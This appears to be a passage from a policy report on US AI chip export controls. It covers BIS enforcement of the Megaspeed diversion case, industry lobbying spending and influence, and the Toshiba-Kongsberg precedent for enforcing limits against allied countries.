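BIS's penalty guidelines set a starting point based on how serious the breach was and whether the company reported it. This can be as high as twice the value of the sale for a serious breach that investigators discovered, and is at most half the value for a lesser one that the company disclosed itself. The Applied Materials and Bosch penalties fall exactly at those two levels, so the guidelines could explain the difference without any favour to Germany. The Cadence total is higher because it includes a criminal case. These three cases therefore do not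 establish that Washington is more lenient with allied companies.

How much such fines deter companies depends on the size of the deal. Applied Materials paid less than 1 percent of a year's revenue. But the maximum civil penalty rises with the value of the goods, so a company responsible for diverting $2.5 billion of servers could face a $5 billion fine, which would matter even to a large server maker.

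A data-centre operator in a partner country is harder to fine, since it may have no American assets and can ignore the demand. Washington's practical sanction is to cut off the operator's chip supply, as it did with Megaspeed. Nvidia had given up Megaspeed's business long before BIS acted.

### BIS's capacity and the Commerce Department's conduct

The November rule gives more work to BIS, a small agency. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026 to cover all controlled exports, not just chips. Nvidia now brings in that much revenue in less than five hours. In 2025, a single BIS export-control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia.

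The inspection of Megaspeed shows the limits of what one officer can do. It was what BIS calls a post-shipment verification, in which officials check that goods are where the exporter said they would be. Megaspeed took part voluntarily, and Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang the same day. But many of the servers under investigation had gone to Malaysia, so inspecting an office in Singapore could not establish where they were.

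BIS can make up for its small size by relying on foreign police, but it has to help them in return. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said Supermicro gave investigators only limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with American officials at a meeting in July 2025 and asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times from September. It said it had still received little help by November 2026. The Justice Department was by then building its own case against people at Supermicro and may not have wanted to share evidence. But Singapore's police had to decide in February whether they could charge Alice Huang without records they considered relevant.

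Critics in the United States have said that enforcement is too slow. Members of Congress and some Trump administration officials objected that Megaspeed was still free to buy American technology in November 2026, two years after Commerce had begun to investigate it. Commerce and Justice replied in their joint statement that they do not normally discuss open investigations but that the public interest justified doing so in this case. They cited the records request, the inspection and the criminal inquiry as evidence that they had acted.

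The reply is a good answer to the charge that officials ignored Megaspeed, but it is less convincing on why the blacklisting took so long. Prosecutors sometimes ask for a delay to avoid alerting their suspects, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the June 2025 inspection, and the *New York Times* had reported it that October. Commerce acted against the company 11 days after Jensen Huang resigned, when waiting had suddenly become more politically damaging.

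There are also signs that others in the administration had taken over the matter from Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely attribute their own rules to others. The phrase might reflect ordinary coordination, or Commerce officials might have used it to distance themselves from a rule they did not want.

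BIS must now handle applications from local buyers in five countries while data centres around the world seek permission to keep their Chinese customers past 17 February. If it falls behind, honest buyers in Malaysia will have to wait along with suspicious ones, while nearby American-owned data centres keep receiving chips.

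## How much of the policy lobbying explains

In 2025, Nvidia spent nearly eight times as much on federal lobbying as in 2024, BIS gave up the Diffusion Rule, and Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia had opposed both measures, but it might have got the same results without spending anything. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, wrote in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* that the "spending paid off" for the tech industry as a whole.

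### What counts as influence

Lobbying influences a policy if the policy would have been different without the lobbying. Nobody can observe that alternative, so any claim of influence is partly a guess about what officials would have done on their own.

Whether a company got what it wanted doesn't show how much its lobbying mattered. Suppose the Trump administration had a 90 percent chance of dropping the Diffusion Rule without any lobbying, and the companies' lobbying raised that to 95 percent. Lobbying then added only five points to the chance of the outcome they wanted. Now suppose lobbying cut a bill's chance of passing from 80 percent to 40, and the bill passed anyway. That lobbying had a much larger effect, 40 points, even though it failed to stop the bill.

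A company can also get the policy it wants because someone else lobbied for it. Emirati officials spent years pressing for easier chip exports to the UAE, which Nvidia also wanted. A company that fails to stop a rule may still have changed its details. Oracle attacked a draft of the Diffusion Rule that gave exporters 60 days to comply, and the final rule gave them 120. BIS may have made that change because of Oracle's criticism or for its own reasons.

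It would be good evidence of influence if an official changed position soon after hearing from a company and had no other obvious reason to. Records of what officials planned to do before the company contacted them would be stronger evidence. Little evidence of either kind is public for AI chips, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security has to keep licensing information confidential.

### What the companies spent

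Organisations that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table uses Issue One's analyses of these reports, including *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The 2024 figures for Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are estimates calculated from the percentage changes Issue One published.

| Company | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) | April to June 2026 ($ million) |
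| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.25 |
| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 10.1 | about 3 |
| Alphabet (Google) | about 14.9 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Meta | about 24.3 | 26.3 | nearly 6 |

NVIDIA (2026) reported spending another $1.29 million on lobbying from January to March, so it spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in an average half of 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

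Amazon spent $17.89 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Oracle spent about $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) reported $450,000 for the first quarter. It spent a record $1.8 million in 2025 (Turner, *Brian Mast*, 2026, summarizing CBS News reporting).

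Nvidia's lobbying spending rose sharply from almost nothing, but it is still less than half of Microsoft's. Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter was more than 20,000 times what it spent on lobbying in all of 2025. The company could easily have spent far more, so the size of its lobbying budget is weak evidence of how much it cared about export controls.

Published totals also vary by source. For 2025, Bloomberg reported that Alphabet spent $13.1 million on lobbying, while Issue One reported $16.6 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by a government watchdog, found that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. The most likely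 reason is that the two groups treat outside lobbying firms differently. A company's own figure should already include what it pays those firms, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains, so adding the firms' reports to it counts that money twice.

### What the figures leave out

These sums don't show what a company spent on limits affecting partner countries, because each organisation reports one total per quarter for everything it lobbied on. The Semiconductor Industry Association's $450,000 covered nine areas, including immigration, tax and the regulation of PFAS chemicals. For a hyperscaler like Meta, chip exports may be a very small part of the total.

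Nvidia's lobbying reports clearly show that it lobbied on limits that would affect partner countries, but companies don't have to report which side they took or what changes they asked for. Nvidia spent nearly $1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, more than in all of 2024, and cited the Diffusion Rule by its document number, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. In the last quarter of 2025 it spent $1.46 million and listed the defence bill and the Chip Security Act, according to Quiver Quantitative. In early 2026 it added the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on renting chips over a network.

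The reports also omit some of the most influential people. In general, the law requires a company to register only employees who spend at least a fifth of their work time on lobbying. Nvidia's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists five lobbyists, but not chief executive Jensen Huang or general counsel Tim Teter. An hour-long meeting between a chief executive and the president may influence policy more than a year of a lobbyist's meetings, yet it adds little to the reported total.

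Payments to trade associations are also hard to trace. A shareholder resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, urged Nvidia to disclose more of its lobbying and noted that Intel, Cisco and Qualcomm report how much of their trade association payments is spent on lobbying. Campaign donations and lobbying by foreign governments appear in separate reports.

### The $10.5 million campaign

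On 1 December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Teter, the Nvidia lawyer, had helped run a lobbying effort worth nearly $10.5 million. He has long sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association and helped direct its lobbying. A former official of the association said Teter had co-opted it to oppose stricter controls. Turner recounts that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the association "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls".

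This lobbying aimed to preserve technology sales to China, so the $10.5 million should not count as spending on lobbying over sales to partner countries. The two issues overlap, because the same lobbyists talk to the same officials about both, and a bill like the Chip Security Act would affect both. But a company that cares mainly about China might well accept some limits on partner sales in order to keep selling there.

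It is also unclear how CBS reached its total. Nvidia and the association together spent about $6.8 million in 2025. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) found no source in the filings for the other $3.7 million. CBS may have counted some money twice by adding fees paid to outside firms, or included more than one year of spending.

### How the companies reach officials

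Access to the president and the commerce secretary has attracted more attention than any other lobbying channel. Huang met separately with President Trump and a group of Republican senators on 3 December 2025, while Congress was finishing the defence bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*. Revolving Door Project's *Jensen Huang* notes that Trump also put Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison on his council of science and technology advisers. Three people told CBS that Teter spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day.

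Frequent contact with officials shows that companies had the chance to influence policy, but not that they did. The best evidence that they did concerns China. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there. In July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant those licences. The same officials had reversed their own decision within three months, which is better evidence of influence than a new president undoing his predecessor's rule. But officials linked the reversal to trade talks with Beijing, which could also explain it.

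Access might also affect which cases the government pursues. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quoted a source who said cases had "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI. These are allegations. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. After Huang resigned, senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. If they obtain records of what Nvidia asked for and how officials responded, there could be much less guesswork about how lobbying affected the policy.

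Companies also have technical information that officials lack, and BIS consulted their specialists before revising its chip thresholds in 2023. An official who sets a threshold needs to know which products it will catch and how easily a company could design a chip that falls below it. Nvidia knows this about its own chips years before anyone in government does. It can influence a rule without saying anything false by explaining the drawbacks of a strict threshold in more detail than the ways around a loose one. But officials need the information, and a rule written without it could be worse for everyone, so the consultation doesn't prove that BIS made concessions.

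Trade associations let companies lobby as a group. The day before BIS released the Diffusion Rule, Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, wrote to congressional leaders asking Congress to overturn the rule if Trump did not, according to *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025). NVIDIA lists the council among its memberships. An association can say things that a member applying for licences might not want to say under its own name. It also has to satisfy its other members, which is one reason the former official's complaint about Teter matters.

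Investment pledges give officials something to announce. BIS cited Emirati investment in the United States when it upgraded the UAE. Pledges by American companies have less certain results. In April 2025 Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, and the government still imposed the H20 licence requirement that month.

Former officials know who makes a decision and what that person worries about, and four of Nvidia's five in-house lobbyists in early 2026 had worked in government. One had been a White House aide in Trump's first term, another a senior Homeland Security official under Biden, and a third legislative director for Representative Michael McCaul, who chaired the House committee that oversees export controls. Nvidia's outside lobbyists have included a former chief of staff to the Democratic leader in the House,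 according to the congressional data service Legis1. These hires suggest that Nvidia wanted a hearing from both parties, but they don't show what either party did differently afterwards.

### Two accounts of when lobbying works

The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained why small groups with a lot at stake often organise better than large groups with a little at stake each. A company has reason to lobby when:

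increase in its chance of success × value of success to the company > cost of lobbying

Suppose a limit on partner sales would cost Nvidia $1 billion in profit and a campaign against it would cost $5 million. The campaign is worthwhile if it raises Nvidia's chance of defeating the limit by more than half a percentage point. Suppose the same limit would give the American public security worth $1 billion. That is about $3 a person, and everyone would benefit whether or not they lobbied, so almost nobody would write to Congress.

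Olson's theory predicts that limits on partner sales will be rare and that any that pass will have exemptions for the largest American companies. But the theory is better at predicting who will lobby than who will win, and it works less well when large companies are on both sides. Anthropic, which has supported tighter chip controls, spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, compared with Nvidia's $1.25 million.

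In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues tested the role of money by following 98 issues for four years, chosen at random from those that Washington lobbyists were working on. Most ended with no change in policy. The side with more money did not win much more often, partly because rich and poor groups usually fought on the same side. Support from senior government officials predicted success better than money did.

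The study did not conclude that money is useless. Existing policy already reflects the advantages that rich groups had in earlier fights, so a tendency to leave policy unchanged can protect those groups without new spending. When policy did change, it often changed a lot.

Applied to chip exports, their findings suggest that proposed limits will usually fail regardless of who opposes them, that lobbying budgets will say little about the outcome, and that policy will change when the officials in charge or the public mood changes. The findings probably fit Congress better than BIS, because a bill's opponents can stop it in either chamber, in negotiations or through a presidential veto, whereas BIS can act quickly on its own.

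### The six episodes compared

The table applies both accounts to the main decisions about partner sales since January 2025. "Probably" means that the companies' position is inferred from their commercial interests.

| Episode | What chipmakers wanted | What hyperscalers wanted | Result | Best explanation other than lobbying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Rule adopted, January 2025 | No worldwide licence requirement | Microsoft and Oracle opposed the rule | BIS issued it | Biden officials put security and control first, and were about to leave office |
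| Diffusion Rule rescinded, May 2025 | Rescission | Oracle wanted it gone; Microsoft wanted to end the caps but keep the security standards | BIS stopped enforcing all of it | A new president wanted to undo Biden's rule and promote exports |
| GAIN AI Act dropped, December 2025 | Removal from the defence bill | Microsoft and Amazon supported the act | Negotiators left it out | The White House opposed it |
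| Draft global permit rule, March 2026 | Probably withdrawal | Probably withdrawal, or an exemption | Commerce withdrew it | Officials disagreed among themselves |
| UAE upgrade, July 2026 | Probably sales without a licence for each order | Probably licence-free supply of their own data centres | BIS exempted a list of buyers, including eight US companies | The UAE helped in the war with Iran and did its own lobbying |
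| November 2026 rule | Probably no new licences | Probably freedom to build and to rent to any customer | Licences for five countries, with a US-company exemption, and a worldwide limit on Chinese customers | The Megaspeed case and Huang's resignation made inaction costly |

Across the six episodes, the industry never defeated a president who was determined to impose a limit. Chipmakers got the result they wanted in four, but each time the White House wanted it too, or at least objected to the alternative. Chipmakers lost the other two, when an administration had decided to act against them.

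The first two episodes come closest to a natural experiment because they concern the same rule. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against it in 2024 and lost. Four months after its release they had won, using mostly the same arguments. The biggest change in between was the president, which fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding about senior officials. But Nvidia also spent more on lobbying in the first three months of 2025 than in all of 2024, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new administration from that of the extra spending. BIS also dropped the security standards, which suggests that officials weren't simply following the most moderate company's advice.

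Lobbying spending is a poor explanation for the outcome of the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft and Amazon supported the act and lost, though together they spent more than five times as much on lobbying in 2025 as Nvidia. The comparison is rough, because they may have spent very little of that money on this act, which mattered far more to Nvidia. Olson's theory would predict more effort from Nvidia, but it doesn't clearly predict the result, because the act's supporters were also large companies with a direct interest.

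This is still the episode in which lobbying is most likely to have changed the outcome. The Senate had passed the provision as part of its defence bill, so somebody had to get it removed. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* credits Nvidia, but also notes that the White House lobbied against the provision and that its AI adviser, David Sacks, had repeatedly argued for selling more chips to China. Sacks's record suggests that the White House already agreed with Nvidia and did not need persuading, though Nvidia could still have helped by giving him technical arguments to use with others.

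Huang's visit to Washington on 3 December probably was not decisive. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the act out before 1 p.m. that day, so any persuasion that mattered had most likely happened earlier.

The March draft is weaker evidence of lobbying's influence, because the White House had publicly objected to it. The president's opposition is enough to explain why the department backed away from the rule.

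Lobbying may have influenced the UAE upgrade, but the Emirati government ran the documented campaign. American companies benefited from the upgrade, and its list of exempt buyers closely fits Olson's prediction, as does the exemption for US companies in the November rule. BIS could also defend both exemptions on security grounds. Without earlier drafts, it is impossible to tell whether a hyperscaler asked for the exemptions or an official thought of them first.

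The November rule is the strongest evidence that chipmakers don't control this policy. It imposed licences on four of Nvidia's Southeast Asian markets when the company had more lobbyists than ever. It also followed a scandal, which is when Baumgartner and colleagues would expect a long-blocked change to become possible. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the Commerce Department, had directed the rule. Teter was in constant contact with Commerce officials, so his access might have protected Nvidia until other people took over. But Nvidia had also reported lobbying the Treasury and the Council on trade earlier in the year.

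Baumgartner and colleagues' finding about the status quo holds for Congress but not for BIS. Neither the GAIN AI Act nor the March draft changed existing policy. In the other four episodes, BIS changed its rules or its enforcement, loosening controls twice and tightening them twice. Because BIS can act this fast, companies have more chances to get the policies they want but are less likely to keep them.

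The episodes suggest that each administration's own preferences decided whether limits got looser or tighter, and that lobbying had more effect on the details and perhaps the timing. This judgement rests on six prominent cases, several of them connected, and leaves out limits that officials never proposed because they expected a fight with the industry. For 18 months after May 2025, Malaysian-owned companies could buy advanced chips without a licence, although BIS already knew that chips might be leaking through the region. If officials delayed acting because they feared Nvidia's reaction, that was also industry influence, but lobbying reports would not show it.

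## Whether commercial interests make enforcement against allies unlikely

If a partner country broke an agreed limit on AI, Washington could threaten to cut off its chips. One argument for doubting the threat is that American companies earn a great deal from data centres in partner countries and would resist any enforcement that cut those earnings. On this view, their resistance usually works, and nobody with an opposing interest is strong enough to overcome it.

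### How well the premises hold

Large sums are at stake. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. At about $40,000 each, they would cost $24 billion, or 5 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its current rate. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment as a data-centre hub since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Google alone has a $15 billion project there (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

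The chip shortage gives Nvidia less reason to oppose enforcement against allies, because it can sell chips denied to one partner to other buyers. Hyperscalers still have a strong reason to oppose it, since a company like Google can't move a half-finished data center and its power supply out of Malaysia. Google has more to lose from enforcement with every site it completes, and Nvidia will have more to lose when the shortage ends.

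Whether chipmakers and hyperscalers would resist enforcement depends on which company Washington punishes. A hyperscaler might gain customers if a locally owned competitor lost its chip supply. Microsoft wanted strict security standards for data-centre operators, and Nvidia reportedly halted shipments to four Southeast Asian countries without being told to. But if Washington punished a hyperscaler, the companies would mostly be on the same side. Nvidia would defend one of its largest customers, and any AI developer renting the affected data centre would also oppose the penalty.

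The claim that corporate resistance usually prevails is the weakest of the four. In the main disputes since January 2025, chipmakers won only when the White House shared their view or disliked the alternative. But those disputes were mostly about general rules, and punishing one company for one breach is less public. Such punishment depends on evidence that the companies partly control, and a company can benefit considerably just by delaying it. Outsiders still can't tell whether lobbying contributed to the 17-month gap between Megaspeed's inspection and its blacklisting.

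The companies also have powerful opponents. Members of Congress from both parties have got three chip bills as far as the final defence package, and BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the November 2026 rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Supporters at one agency can't protect a company if the White House assigns a rule to another.

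However, nearly all of this opposition is about China. It might not arise if a partner broke a limit without benefiting China.

### Keeping chips from China and holding partners to a ceiling

The US government already acts to stop partners from passing chips or computing power to China. The US government has never tried to hold a partner to an international limit on the partner's own AI development, such as a cap on the computing power at any one site, because no such limit exists.

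The evidence on diversion is fairly encouraging for enforcement. The November rule requires licences and also threatens partner governments directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) listed possible consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion", including import restrictions and a lower status in the US export-control system. Malaysia cooperated quickly. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that, the day after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the Malaysian government said it would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host or serve them.

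That cooperation has limits. On 1 December 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in the country by US companies be exported only to the United States, but would not accept similar restrictions on companies from China or anywhere else. Anwar was describing chip production, but a partner could draw the same distinction for data centres, accepting Washington's authority over American companies on its soil while rejecting it over all others.

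Researchers have designed international limits on AI development in some detail, but they have said less about who would punish a friendly country for breaking them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an agreement under which a coalition of countries would restrict frontier AI development. It acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors could locate chips and check that nobody is using them for a large training run. It assumes substantial political will and does not cover enforcement.

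Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job of securing compliance into three tasks:

- preventing anyone from acquiring computing resources outside the agreed controls
- detecting any capacity that is outside them
- preventing capacity that is under control from escaping it.

Export licences and the Megaspeed investigation concern the first two. A Japanese data centre that openly exceeds a ceiling falls under the third, where Washington has no enforcement record.

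BIS would enforce limits against an ally with the same licences, delivery reports and blacklists it uses in other cases, and the November rule shows that an administration will sometimes accept losses for American sellers. It's much less clear that the same people would want to use those tools this way.

A senator might want to keep Nvidia's chips out of China so that the United States and its allies have more computing power than China does. A larger data centre in Japan serves that goal, so the senator could, without contradiction, vote to track every chip in Malaysia and oppose punishing Japan for training too large a model. If China had accepted the same limit on model size and inspectors could check it, the senator might support the agreement. But if Japan then broke the limit, punishing it would weaken an ally, and ignoring the breach would give China a reason to leave.

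A ceiling could therefore go unenforced even if no company lobbied against it. Some companies might lobby for enforcement, because an American AI developer that had stayed under the ceiling would have good reason to want a Japanese or British competitor held to it.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The closest precedent is CoCom, the body through which the United States and its allies coordinated limits on sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Wrubel (1989) explained in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* that CoCom was voluntary, with no treaty behind it and no penalties for members that ignored its rules. Each government enforced the rules on its own companies. Wrubel wrote that until the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, Washington had overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressure might destroy CoCom. An agreement on AI could create the same fear, independent of any concern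 for corporate profits.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg agreed to sell the Soviet Union large milling machines and the computers that guided them. A spy ring had told Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers, and the milling machines could make quieter propellers. The machines had nine independently controlled axes, but to get export licences the companies declared machines with only two, bound for a civilian site in Leningrad. The equipment went to the Soviet Union in 1983 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

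The affair became public in April 1987. That July, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio-cassette player with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate then voted to bar the whole Toshiba group from the American market for five years, which would cost Toshiba $2.5 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba*.

Much of the lobbying against the ban came from Toshiba's American customers. Tektronix, a maker of electronic instruments, worked with Hewlett-Packard, AT&T and Compaq. Tektronix's lobbyist said the company could have replaced the Toshiba motors in its printers but not the memory chips, because the other suppliers together couldn't make enough. Senator Jake Garn, who wrote the ban, called the campaign the most intense of his 14 years in Washington. Toshiba paid one law firm $4.3 million for a year's work, and Senator John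 Heinz estimated that the whole effort cost more than $9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*.

Japan's government lobbied too. Its trade minister, Hajime Tamura, made an emergency trip to Washington in July 1987 and later called the planned sanctions "deplorable", as the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reported.

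The sanctions that became law in August 1988 were far lighter. For three years, they banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States and restricted federal purchases from its parent. An executive order carried out the sanctions against both Toshiba and Kongsberg. In the spring, the compromise seemed likely to cost Toshiba about $200 million a year, or $600 million in all, compared with $12.5 billion under the Senate's ban. By October, the estimate for lost government sales was only about $100 million a year. Exemptions for national security and other reasons were likely to let Toshiba keep most of those sales, and Heinz concluded that "up to a point crime does pay".

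The customers' lobbying probably explains only some of this reduction. The House had passed its trade bill before the scandal and included no sanctions on Toshiba, so negotiators were always likely to settle on weaker sanctions than the Senate's. Officials at the White House and the State, Defense and Commerce departments also opposed heavy sanctions, arguing that punishing Toshiba would make it harder to get Japan to tighten its own controls.

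The threat of American sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions themselves. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a penalty worth more than $100 million, or 12 percent of the company's exports, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Japan later prosecuted other exporters. In 1989 a manager at Daikin received a suspended prison sentence for unlicensed sales of a chemical to the Soviet Union, according to court records published by the National Academies Press, and the company lost the right to export to the communist bloc for six months.

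With AI chips, partner countries mostly depend on American suppliers. A data centre in Japan needs Nvidia's processors, whereas Tektronix needed Toshiba's memory. A manufacturer facing a stopped production line has more reason to worry than a chipmaker with a waiting list. But Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips and on South Korean companies for much of the memory. If a penalty led either partner to retaliate, Nvidia and its American customers would face the same threat to their supply that Tektronix did.

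Washington would also rely mainly on export restrictions, which BIS can impose in days, whereas banning imports from Toshiba took an act of Congress and 16 months of argument. Congress considered something closer to a chip cut-off in the 1980s. The CIA's *Administration Position Paper on COCOM*, a declassified Reagan administration document, discusses provisions that would have forced Washington to restrict American technology exports to any CoCom member with an inadequate control system. It raises the possibility of giving the government more discretion to impose sanctions.

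Toshiba Machine had also deceived its own government and helped the Soviet navy. An ally that built too large a data centre might not have deceived anyone or helped an adversary, and members of Congress would be less likely to react with the same anger. The case is therefore better evidence about diversion to China than about breaches of a ceiling. It suggests that the penalty can shrink if the offender is important to American companies, even when the breach is flagrant and the public is angry.

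### Three imagined breaches

Suppose the United States and its partners agree that no site may hold more computing power than a million H100s. An operator then installs the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, or about 370,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, and the United States stops deliveries in response.

The chips already installed would keep running. If they wear out evenly over five years, the time a cut-off needs to bring the site back under the ceiling is:

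years = 5 × (1 − ceiling ÷ chips installed)

5 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.25) = 1 year

During that year, the excess would average 125,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 15 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. A site at twice the ceiling would take two and a half years to fall below it. If its chips were all new, most might run for several years before needing replacement.

| Site over the ceiling | Who would lobby against a penalty | What Washington could withhold | Effect on installed chips |
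| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US hyperscaler's campus in the UAE | The hyperscaler, its tenants, Nvidia and the Emirati government | Licence-free deliveries | Within days if US law allowed a shutdown order; otherwise a year or more |
| Locally owned data centre in Malaysia | Its owner and lenders, the Malaysian government and perhaps Nvidia | Export licences | A year or more, unless Malaysia acted itself |
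| State-backed project in Japan or Britain | The allied government, US diplomats and defence officials, Nvidia and any American tenants | Chips, once BIS had imposed a licence requirement | A year or more, unless the ally backed down |

The campus in the UAE would be the easiest to stop, though it might be the hardest to punish. A US court could order its owner to switch off the excess chips without waiting for them to wear out, but Congress would probably have to create that power when it adopted the ceiling, because export rules mainly control deliveries and transfers. Removing the company from BIS's list of approved recipients in the UAE would affect only future shipments.

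The hyperscaler would say that a shutdown would cut off innocent customers. The UAE could hint that it might delay its next investment in the United States. Arms-control officials, and perhaps rival hyperscalers that had respected the ceiling, would favor enforcement. The most likely result is a long grace period or a request that the other countries raise the ceiling.

Washington would be much less constrained in enforcing the rules in Malaysia. The operator would need a licence for every new shipment and would have few supporters in Congress. American hyperscalers nearby could take over some of its customers. Nvidia would have little reason to object during a shortage.

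Lenders could hurt a Malaysian operator before a cut-off affected its computing power. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026, three days before BIS released its rule, bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. In *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former project manager says that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". An operator still building would feel this pressure within weeks, but one that had finished building and repaid its loans could ignore it.

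The outcome might then depend on the Malaysian government, which could order the operator to comply. It acted quickly against the seven blacklisted companies, but they were accused of diverting chips, and dropping them did Malaysia little harm. Closing part of a Malaysian-owned site would be harder to explain to voters. The government also has reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States, which was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, at about 60 billion ringgit, compared with 38 billion from China. Huawei also could not soon supply enough chips to replace a site of this size, which would have more computing power than all the chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

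A state-backed project in Japan or Britain would be the most difficult case. Most buyers in both countries need no licence for AI chips. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary extend its licence requirement to more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so the legal step could be quick. Persuading an administration to take it would be much harder. The State and Defense departments opposed heavy sanctions on Toshiba in 1988 and would probably defend an allied government at least as strongly.

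American companies might well also oppose enforcement against allies. Nscale, for example, planned to supply Microsoft, so an American hyperscaler could be the main tenant of a British site. Japanese companies sell chipmaking machines to American factories, whose owners would fear Japanese retaliation.

Washington also couldn't rely on the ally to enforce the ceiling, the way it relied on Japan to punish Toshiba Machine, because the ally's own government would be exceeding it. Washington would probably bargain, perhaps offering the ally more computing power in the United States if it reduced its own site. Only an ally that expected to need many more chips soon would have a strong reason to accept.

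Washington would thus be most willing to punish the Malaysian operator, but it could not quickly act against the chips already installed there. It could act against the American-owned chips in the UAE within days, but it would face the best-connected opponents if it tried.

### What would make enforcement likelier

Refusing to sell to a partner country costs Nvidia least during a chip shortage, when American buyers also welcome the extra supply. Officials have already applied this reasoning to China in a January 2026 Federal Register rule, which limits a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. But a shortage makes enforcement easier only when the United States sells the scarce product. In 1988 the scarce product was memory made by Toshiba, the offender, so the shortage protected the company.

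Enforcement can divide companies, because those that obey a limit resent competitors that don't. In 1976 the American firm Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Wrubel recounts that French sellers had already exported similar machines without asking CoCom, which then refused the American application. Cyril Bath lost the sale, and the Soviet Union got presses anyway. A hyperscaler that had kept its sites within a limit would have a similar grievance against one that hadn't, and could give officials detailed evidence.

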